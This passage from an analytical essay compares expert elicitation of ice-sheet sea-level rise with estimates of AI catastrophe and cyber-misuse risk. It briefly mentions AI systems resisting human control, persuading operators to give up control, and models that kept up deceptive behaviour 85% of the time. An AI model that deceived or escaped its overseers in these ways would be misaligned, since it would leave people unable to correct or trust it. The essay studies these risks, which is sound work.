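Dependence mattered less than the choice of expert. Including it raised the 95th percentile for seven of the eight weighted experts, but the highest of the eight percentiles was still more than twice the lowest, a disagreement too large for better copulas to resolve.

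### Chains of steps in AI risk

Modellers add the ice sheets' contributions to sea-level rise, but they multiply the probabilities of the steps that lead to an AI catastrophe. Suppose a catastrophe requires three steps: a company builds a system capable enough to resist human control, the system pursues goals its makers did not intend, and people fail to stop it in time. If a researcher answers a separate question about each step and gives each a probability of 30%, and the steps are independent, the catastrophe has a probability of 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%.

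Now the organisers ask him how likely the second step is if the first has happened, and how likely the third is if the first two have. He says 60% both times. The product is 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 10.8%, which is four times as high.

Jonas's conditional answers are consistent with his earlier ones. If he thinks the second step has a 60% chance when the first has happened and about a 17% chance when it has not, its overall chance is still 30%. His three separate answers are compatible with any chance from zero to 30% that all three steps happen, and only the conditional questions can narrow that range. The dependence could also be negative. If the first step frightened governments into shutting systems down, the later steps would become less likely and even 2.7% would be too high.

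Asking for conditional probabilities therefore fixes the arithmetic but leaves other problems. People have to imagine a world in which the earlier steps have already happened, including the ignored warnings and failed safeguards this implies, and they may not adjust their answers far enough. The total also depends on how many steps the story is divided into. Ten steps at 80% each sound like a probable story, but their product is 11%. Splitting the story into more steps without raising the probability of each one lowers the total, and merging steps raises it.

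A chain also describes only one route to disaster. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 22 specialists in AI safety, security and risk modelling discussed such methods. Participants warned that many current models may give only lower bounds on risk, because each covers a few of the very many possible scenarios. Such a model is useful for comparing precautions but much less so for showing that a system is safe.

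Analysts can introduce another error when they pool the experts' answers. Suppose one expert gives each of three steps a 10% probability and another gives each 50%, assuming the earlier steps have happened. If the analysts average the answers for each step, they get 30% per step and a total of 2.7%. If they multiply first, the experts' totals are 0.1% and 12.5%, which average 6.3%. The first method leaves out the fact that the expert who is pessimistic about one step is pessimistic about all of them. The ice-sheet team avoided this error by calculating each expert's total before averaging.

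According to Jackson and colleagues, most current AI risk models assume that their inputs are independent, which is rarely justified. An AI system that is good at one stage of an attack is probably good at the next. Modelling these links properly takes a lot of work, because five inputs form ten pairs and ten inputs form 45, and somebody has to estimate an uncertain number for each pair. The ice-sheet team ignored about two thirds of its pairs to reduce this work. An AI team would have to make similar cuts, with less physical theory to help it choose which pairs to ignore.

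Dependence has the opposite effect on the probability that at least one of several disasters will happen. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Delphi study led from MIT, asked experts for a probability distribution of the harm from each kind of AI risk over five years. They answered under two scenarios, one of which assumed that governments and organisations made pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the danger. Of these experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

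The panel reportedly gave 18 risks a chance above 10%. If each had a chance of exactly 10% and all were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%. If they all happened together or not at all, it would be 10%. A government cannot work out from the separate probabilities which figure is closer to the truth. The categories also overlap, since one event could count as both misuse and a failure of safeguards, so 85% is probably much too high.

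### SaferAI's cyber-risk models

The AI work closest to the ice-sheet protocol comes from SaferAI, a research organisation that tries to turn measurements of AI capability into estimates of harm. It first studied a single step in one kind of cyberattack. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked specialists in AI and cybersecurity how likely a criminal group would be to produce working malicious software with an AI model's help. They invited 20 specialists, of whom 11 accepted and seven answered every question in a two-hour online workshop.

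The experts looked at five problems of increasing difficulty from Cybench, a test of 40 hacking-competition tasks. For each problem, they assumed it was the hardest one an AI model could solve, wrote down a probability, discussed it with a few other experts and revised it. The organisers told them that the group's chance without AI was 25%, a figure from professional forecasters. The experts put the chance at 30 to 35% with the AI models of the time, and at 40 to 65% with a model that could solve nearly everything in the test.

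The pilot had some of the same problems as the ice-sheet panel. The organisers excluded two experts' answers after learning that the experts had misread the question. Giving everyone the 25% figure also made the answers comparable but risked anchoring them to it, much as the early results in the briefing note may have anchored the ice-sheet panel's answers.

A full study followed in December 2025. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine types of attack, from simple email fraud to espionage by a state. In each model the expected damage per year is a product:

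damage = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The organisers approached 43 experts, and nine took part. They worked on just one of the nine models, which covers ransomware attacks on smaller companies, where criminals demand payment to restore a victim's data or keep it private. Even this one model required 50 estimates from each expert, for ten inputs at five levels of AI capability. The experts answered alone, discussed their reasons in an online workshop run by superforecasters, and then answered again.

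For each input, the experts in the AI study gave the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lay between the two limits. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), a companion paper, explains that this four-part format is meant to reduce overconfidence. The ice-sheet experts had to give values for fixed percentiles rather than choose their own limits.

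### How the cyber models handle dependence and the tail

Murray and colleagues accounted for dependence between the steps of an attack by asking experts for the chance of each step if the previous one had succeeded. This is enough when an attacker must complete all the earlier steps to reach the next one. Each estimated input also depended on the AI model's results in one of two tests, Cybench or BountyBench, which uses real software flaws. A model that did better in both could raise several inputs at once. In the simulation, they picked one expert at random, with equal chances, and drew all the inputs from that person's answers. This keeps a pessimist's answers together, as the ice-sheet method does.

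These measures may not capture a link that appears only in the worst years. For example, a newly discovered flaw in widely used software could bring in more attackers and make each successful attack more costly, which would be tail dependence of the kind the glaciologists described. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025), another companion paper, lists copulas among the tools for linking risk variables, so a later version of the models could include them.

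The human experts thought that AI would increase the expected damage from ransomware, and that the increase would grow as AI systems improved. Their distribution had such a long upper tail that its mean was above the 75th percentile of the simulated outcomes. Much of the expected damage therefore came from a minority of very bad cases, which may also be true for the harbour town.

Murray and colleagues accept that the tail is a weak point. They asked experts about average yearly harm and how uncertain that average was, not about the size of the rarest and most damaging attacks. They suggest modelling those attacks separately and note that a decision-maker may prefer to know the probability that damage exceeds some amount. The ice-sheet panel's 95th percentile gives similar information, because it is the level with a 5% probability of being exceeded.

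For the other eight models, the team replaced the human experts with an AI system, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which it gave five invented expert profiles. Human and simulated experts both answered for the ransomware model, and there the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average. Their estimates of the number of attackers and the amount of damage were up to 70% lower, and the human experts' estimates of the increase in damage were in some cases more than ten times theirs. Such gaps compound because the model multiplies its inputs. If all three quantities in the formula were 70% too low, the result would be 97% too low.

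The best AI systems of autumn 2025 raised expected damage in seven of the nine models and lowered it in two. The two decreases are partly a product of the method. The simulated experts argued that AI tools could mislead or slow down skilled attackers, but they also gave narrower and more symmetric ranges than the team had used for a world without AI. A long upper tail raises the mean, so cutting it off lowers expected damage even if the typical attack is just as harmful.

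Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers and think the models are more useful for setting priorities. This distinction is reasonable because, as Jackson and colleagues point out, two models can produce very different estimates of annual damage but the same answer about which precaution would reduce it most.

### The cyber studies against the three standards

The cyber studies do much better than ESPAI on the first standard, that each question should have one clear meaning. Their questions specify who attacks whom, what the AI system can do and which step has already succeeded. They don't reach the ice-sheet standard, because a Cybench task describes an AI system much less directly than a temperature describes a warmer world. Two experts who saw the same task could imagine quite different systems. In the larger study, one expert's estimate with AI was a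 third of the figure supplied for a world without it, and another expert gave the same answer at every level of capability. Either might have had a reason, but both answers look like signs of misunderstanding or fatigue.

Neither study meets the second standard, because the experts' weights did not depend on any test against known answers. In the larger study, the team checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their best guesses were further from the group's average. The correlation varied from 0.08 to 0.8 between experts, with a mean of 0.38, which shows that some allowed for disagreement far more than others. The correlations do not measure accuracy, and Murray and colleagues acknowledge that the whole group could be far from the truth.

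The third standard requires a check of the pooling rule. The pilot paper cites research in which a discussion round made people's answers more accurate, but it has no such evidence for using equal weights with these panels. With nine experts and a product of several inputs, one person's very high answers could account for much of the mean. Without test scores, the organisers have no grounds for giving that person more or less weight.

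Checking the results against real attacks would also be difficult. Jackson and colleagues explain that incident records often leave out whether the attackers used AI, and that sources report very different losses for the same events. Comparing these attacks with a world without AI will get harder as more attackers use AI, until researchers can measure the difference only through experiments with volunteers.

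The experts themselves would be easier to check. Organisers could ask them for percentiles on figures that police forces, insurers or security companies have collected but not yet published, such as the number of ransomware reports in the last quarter or the median payment. The Great Lakes team tested its experts this way, and 16 such questions would take the cyber panel much less time than the 50 estimates it has already given.

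## How institutions and critics treat the numbers

In its 2021 report, the IPCC published the 2018 ice-sheet panel's estimates but kept them out of its main range, which left coastal planners to decide how to use them. Governments must also decide how far to trust estimates of extinction risk from AI, but these estimates vary far more and come from people whom nobody has tested on comparable questions.

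### How the IPCC used the 2018 panel

The IPCC's sea-level chapter, *AR6 WGI Chapter 09*, sorts physical processes by how confidently they can be projected and bases its "likely" range only on those with at least medium confidence. For very high emissions, that range is 63 to 102 cm by 2100. As in the 2013 report, "likely" allows for outcomes outside the range, in this case up to about a one-in-six chance of a higher rise.

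The panel's projections were given low confidence because individual experts might have allowed for processes that nobody can yet quantify well, and because nobody had examined the experts' reasoning in detail.

The IPCC's first reason is an odd criticism, because the organisers convened the panel partly to cover such processes, which models often leave out. Horton and Grandey describe models and expert elicitation as complementary for that reason. The second reason is fairer, because although the experts said which mechanisms mattered most to them, their percentiles don't show how much of a long tail comes from cliff collapse.

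The IPCC also gave low confidence to a 2021 projection by DeConto and colleagues that includes cliff collapse in Antarctica. It then combined the sources in a "p-box" (probability box), which keeps the lowest and highest values that any source gives for each percentile, rather than averaging the distributions. The table shows total sea-level rise for very high emissions, in centimetres above the 1995–2014 average.

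| Source of the ice-sheet figures | Median, 2100 | 17th to 83rd percentile, 2100 | 17th to 83rd percentile, 2150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models, medium-confidence processes only | 77 | 63 to 102 | 102 to 189 |
| The 2018 panel | 101 | 70 to 161 | 123 to 293 |
| Antarctic model with cliff collapse | 99 | 82 to 119 | 258 to 483 |
| Combined low-confidence range | 88 | 63 to 161 | 102 to 483 |

The combined range for 2100 runs from the ordinary models' low estimate to the panel's high estimate. For 2150, the top of the range comes from the cliff-collapse model and is almost two metres above the panel's figure.

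A planner can read the last row to mean that none of the three sources puts the chance of a rise above 161 cm by 2100 at more than about one in six. The IPCC did not have to decide how much weight each source deserved, but a single doubtful model can therefore set the end of the range.

The IPCC describes the panel's Antarctic range for 2100 (2 to 56 cm) as consistent with the cliff-collapse model's (19 to 53 cm). This agreement only weakly confirms either range, because DeConto, who helped develop the model, also sat on the panel.

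The claim that low-confidence processes have little influence on low-emissions projections up to 2100 is also debatable. The 83rd percentile is 80 cm with the panel's figures and 61 cm with the models. Most of the gap comes from Greenland, where the panel's 83rd percentile is 30 cm and the models' is 10 cm. Some of the gap may arise because the IPCC matched the panel's +2 °C path to a scenario that warms slightly less. But even for 2 °C of warming, the top of the models' likely range is only 69 cm.

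The IPCC was even more cautious with an ordinary opinion survey. It plotted the answers from a 2020 survey of 106 sea-level experts beside the other projections as context, but did not use them to calculate its own ranges.

### Planning with low-confidence numbers

The harbour town's council has to decide whether to build, and the town's wall stands 100 cm above today's highest tides. Under very high emissions, the models imply roughly a 17% chance that the sea rises above the wall by 2100, and the panel's estimates imply about 50%. Both figures ignore local differences in sea level and the few centimetres of rise since the baseline period.

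Planners at the Port of Los Angeles faced a similar decision about whether to strengthen container terminals against extreme floods at the next upgrade. Sriver, Lempert and colleagues worked on it with the port's technical staff in *Characterizing uncertain sea-level rise projections to support investment decisions*. The terminal edges are about 3.7 metres above mean sea level, but the high-voltage lines beneath them are at 2.8 metres.

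The researchers started with the decision, whereas the usual method is to agree on a probability distribution for sea level and then calculate the best choice. They ran a cost-benefit calculation across many possible futures, identified those in which strengthening would pay for itself, and worked out how probable those futures would need to be to justify it. They could then compare that threshold with projections of differing quality, including low-confidence ones.

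The study was idealised and came out before the 2018 panel's results. A conventional probabilistic analysis led to similar recommendations, so the new method didn't change the advice. But the method shows when a disputed number matters. Suppose raising the harbour wall costs €10 million and would prevent €80 million of damage if the sea rose above the wall's present height. Interest aside, the work pays for itself if the chance of that is above 12.5%. Under very high emissions, the estimates from the models and the panel are both higher than this, so the council can build without deciding which to believe. If the wall would prevent only €30 million of damage, the threshold is 33%, and the council has to choose between the estimates.

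*Allowances for evolving coastal flood risk under uncertain local sea-level rise* (2015) sets out another approach, in which planners mix a projection with a worst case according to how much they trust the projection:

effective probability = β × (probability from the projection) + (1 − β) × (probability if the worst case is certain)

Here β is the planner's confidence in the projection, from 0 to 1. If the council sets β at 0.8 and the worst case would exceed the wall's height, the effective probability of exceeding it is 0.8 × 17% + 0.2 × 100%, or about 34%.

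This formula makes the planner's doubts explicit, but it can give the worst case far more weight than it has in the projection. The study uses the projection's 99.9th percentile as the worst case. A council must still choose β, and if it chooses 0.8, it plans as if there were a 20% chance of a level that has only a 0.1% chance of being exceeded under the projection.

### Can an elicited tail be a probability?

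According to Sriver and colleagues, Le Cozannet and others argue that expert knowledge about sea level is compatible with too many different probability distributions, so analysts should use methods that do not require a single one, such as the p-box.

The harbour town's oceanographer, for example, gave a 95th percentile of 130 cm, which is consistent with any probability from zero to 5% that the sea rises more than two metres. If a rise that large would cause €1 billion of damage, the expected damage from it is between zero and €50 million. An analyst who fits a curve to her percentiles gets a precise figure, but much of that precision comes from the choice of curve.

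In *Foundational Aspects for Incorporating Dependencies in Copula-Based Bayesian Networks*, Kurowicka, Aspinall and Cooke reject the idea that "deep uncertainty" is a special case. They point out that risk analysts have always worked with too little data, unvalidated models and no agreed probability distribution. They also see no sense in saying that we "don't know" the distribution, because no true distribution exists, only the experts' own uncertainty, which analysts can measure and test. They call "deep uncertainty" a fig leaf for returning to the unstructured methods of the 1960s, when a group of people simply sat around a table.

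This is a good reply to anyone who uses deep uncertainty as an excuse not to test experts. It also applies to some extent to the IPCC, which rates its confidence from the evidence and the level of agreement. Those ratings are expert judgments too, but nobody scores the experts on seed questions.

The reply is less effective against Le Cozannet's point. Analysts could ask the oceanographer to estimate the chance of more than two metres, but she may have no settled opinion about it. They could check by asking her for a 99th percentile and then, some weeks later, for the chance of exceeding two metres. If the two answers conflict, reporting a range would be more honest. Testing can also reveal that most experts make the same mistake, as it did on some of the ice-sheet seed questions, but it cannot supply a panel whose members have read different papers.

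### The case for ignoring AI extinction probabilities

Estimates of AI extinction risk already reach policymakers. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described her views as techno-optimistic because she put the probability of an AI catastrophe at only 15%. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, use her remark as an example of how experts turn vague fears into precise-looking numbers, which officials then turn back into vague feelings. Narayanan and Kapoor would consider a figure optimistic if it were about a thousand times lower.

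They argue that a government that restricts people's freedom must be able to justify doing so to those who disagree. They consider three ways a forecaster might convince a sceptic and conclude that none works for AI extinction. They do not object to such forecasts as research.

An inductive estimate comes from past cases, as when insurers predict a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. For AI, people have tried comparisons with extinct animals, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these shows whether anyone will build a superintelligent system or lose control of it.

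A deductive estimate comes from a trusted model. Nobody has recorded a civilisation-ending asteroid impact, but astronomers have seen thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to larger ones. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests. There is no equivalent model for AI risk. Some forecasters estimate the computing power of a human brain and assume that a machine needs about as much to match it, but even if they are right, they still can't tell from this whether people could control the machine.

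That leaves subjective estimates. In the 2022 tournament, the middle half of the AI experts answered between 0.25% and 12%, while three quarters of the superforecasters answered 1% or less. Participants supported their answers with stories about how AI might behave, and Narayanan and Kapoor consider these stories no better founded than anyone else's speculation. A good record is sometimes a reason to trust a forecaster, but they argue that no record can show skill at judging extinction.

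They support this with a thought experiment about two forecasters who predict events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. One always gives the true probability, and the other does the same except that it never goes below 1%. Reliably identifying the better forecaster would take around 100 million forecasts with a logarithmic score and around a trillion with a Brier score.

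The test needs this many questions because only one event in a hundred has a true probability below 1%, so the forecasters agree on nearly all of them. If organisers asked only about rare events, they would need far fewer questions. Suppose one forecaster gives each of 300 independent events a 1% chance and another gives each a chance of one in a million. If none of the events happens, that is evidence against the first forecaster's estimate, because a true rate of 1% would produce that result less than 5% of the time. The main difficulty is finding 300 independent events that resemble human extinction, so this objection depends on the earlier one about past cases.

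Their claim that scoring rules push estimates upwards is also weaker than it looks. They argue that an unsure forecaster should choose the higher end of the range, because a logarithmic score sets no limit on the penalty for giving 0% to an event that happens. But they acknowledge in a note that the rule rewards reporting the mean. Someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.01% or 10% should therefore report about 5%, which is far above the lower figure but is the right number for calculating an expected loss.

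### Policy already rests on guesses

In the AI Impacts FAQ, Grace responds to the complaint that researchers shouldn't guess about the future without a good model. She argues that governments cannot avoid guessing, because whether they rush a technology or regulate it, they are betting on how large its benefits and harms will be. She thinks the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever makes the decision.

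Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar bet. They advise governments not to restrict AI development and think restrictions would probably increase the risk. A reader commented under their essay that someone who distrusts every estimate of the risk has little basis for confidence about what would raise it.

They could answer that those who want to restrict freedom bear the burden of proof. That is a reasonable political principle, but it doesn't reduce the risk. People whom a company endangers without their consent might also ask for a justification.

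Grace's argument shows that a government needs some estimate, but not that the survey's figures are accurate, and she does not claim they are. She calls them rough estimates and thinks they are often a better reason to urgently do more careful analysis than to act on the exact numbers. She also notes that the researchers' predictions differ so much that individual researchers must, on average, be fairly inaccurate.

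So neither side would put 5% directly into a cost-benefit calculation, but they disagree about whether the survey should influence governments at all. Narayanan and Kapoor think policymakers should ignore surveys that only report aggregate numbers. Grace replies that the survey disproves the common claim that nobody who works in AI is worried about extinction. She is right about that, even if non-response bias has raised the median.

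Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that suit a range of risk estimates and are useful even if the risk is negligible. This resembles the Los Angeles method. A rule that companies must report serious incidents might be worthwhile at an extinction risk of 0.1%, or for reasons unrelated to extinction. A long halt to development might be worthwhile only if the risk is several per cent, so the case for it depends on which estimate is right. Anyone using this method also has to check the high end of the range, because a policy that does some good at 0.1% could be badly inadequate at 10%.

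Another reader of the essay argued that governments need to know how much a policy would change the risk. Even a better forecast would not show this if it gave only a single probability, because that number already includes a guess about what governments and companies will do. Climate researchers can describe a world with no effort to cut emissions and compare policies with it. A world without any AI safety effort is hard to define, because companies try to make their systems controllable anyway to satisfy customers who want products that follow instructions.

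### Separating evidence from ignorance

*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief for policymakers from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposes asking experts for more than a probability. It starts with the example of a six-sided die of which you have seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. From those three sides, you might put the chance of rolling a star at one third. Your "Belief" in a star is 1/6, because you have firm evidence for only one star among the six sides. The "Plausibility" is 4/6, because up to four sides could have stars. The gap between Belief and Plausibility shows how much you don't know.

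For AI, an expert would split 100% between evidence for a catastrophe, evidence against it, and ignorance. Lohn estimates the probability of a catastrophe by dividing the first share by the sum of the first two, which leaves ignorance out.

| Expert | Evidence for | Evidence against | Ignorance | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 0.05% | 0.15% | 99.8% | 25% |
| Sceptical | 0.05% | 49.95% | 50% | 0.1% |

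The probabilities are the actual estimates of two groups in an earlier study, and the other columns show one way Lohn thinks the groups could have arrived at them. The estimates differ by a factor of 250. In Lohn's example, the groups agree about how strong the case for a catastrophe is but disagree about the case against it and about how much they know.

The method also shows that analysts who overlook experts' shared reading will think the group knows much more than it does. In one of Lohn's examples, two experts each report 70% ignorance. If they studied separate evidence, combining their judgments reduces the ignorance to about 50% and gives a Belief in catastrophe of 7.8%. If they read the same articles, the ignorance stays at 70% and the Belief is 5.2%.

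Lohn accepts that these numbers are no easier to verify than ordinary probabilities, and different rules for combining them can give quite different results. He is more interested in communicating the risk clearly than in measuring it accurately. His advice takes little effort to follow. Officials should keep asking for a probability, but also ask separately how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen and that it won't.

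### What missing theory does to an elicitation

Glaciologists disagree mostly about the strength and timing of physical processes that they all recognise. The IPCC describes the main uncertainty about very high sea levels as "when" rather than "if", because under any warming scenario the sea will, over centuries to millennia, pass the top of the IPCC's likely range for 2100. AI experts, by contrast, disagree about whether a catastrophe will happen at all.

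Glaciologists also disagree about which conceptual models of ice sheets are right, and the IPCC gives this as one reason for the spread of sea-level projections. Cliff collapse may never happen on a large scale. But glaciologists share a good deal of theory and evidence. They know roughly how much ice there is and that the sea once stood several metres higher in a climate not much warmer than today's.

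Shared theory also makes the ice-sheet question easier to break into parts. A mechanism that nobody has thought of would still have to raise the sea mainly through snowfall, runoff or ice flow, so an expert can allow for it by widening a range. AI risk has no comparable list of pathways. In the tournament, some forecasters imagined a system that persuades its operators to give up control, and others imagined one that cools the planet to help computers run faster and accidentally kills everyone. Organisers could ask for the probability of each scenario, but the total would leave out any that nobody had imagined.

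Experts can also use theory to decide what to watch. The IPCC singles out Thwaites Glacier in West Antarctica, which is retreating towards deeper bedrock and would reach it in about 30 years at its present speed. Glaciologists who disagree about instability can still agree that its behaviour there would be informative. For AI, Lohn cites a finding that models kept up deceptive behaviour 85% of the time. Such experiments can reduce some uncertainty by measuring a rate, but they don't show how people would respond to a deceptive system outside the laboratory.

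A new ice-sheet elicitation could address the IPCC's complaint about hidden reasoning without new measurements. The organisers would ask each expert how likely cliff collapse is to begin this century, and then to estimate sea-level rise with and without it. Suppose an expert gives cliff collapse a 10% chance, and puts the probability of more than two metres of rise at 30% with it and 1% without it. Her overall probability is 0.1 × 30% + 0.9 × 1%, or 3.9%. Three of the 3.9 percentage points come from the disputed mechanism. The IPCC could compare her 1% with the ordinary models and report the rest separately. Only observations and better physics can show whether her 10% is about right.

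The same questions would help with AI, because they would show whether two experts disagree about how systems will behave or about whether people could stop those systems. They probably wouldn't bring the experts closer to agreement. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that few people changed their minds in the 2022 tournament, even though the organisers paid participants for persuading others. A follow-up study traced many of the disagreements to differences in worldview that went beyond AI.
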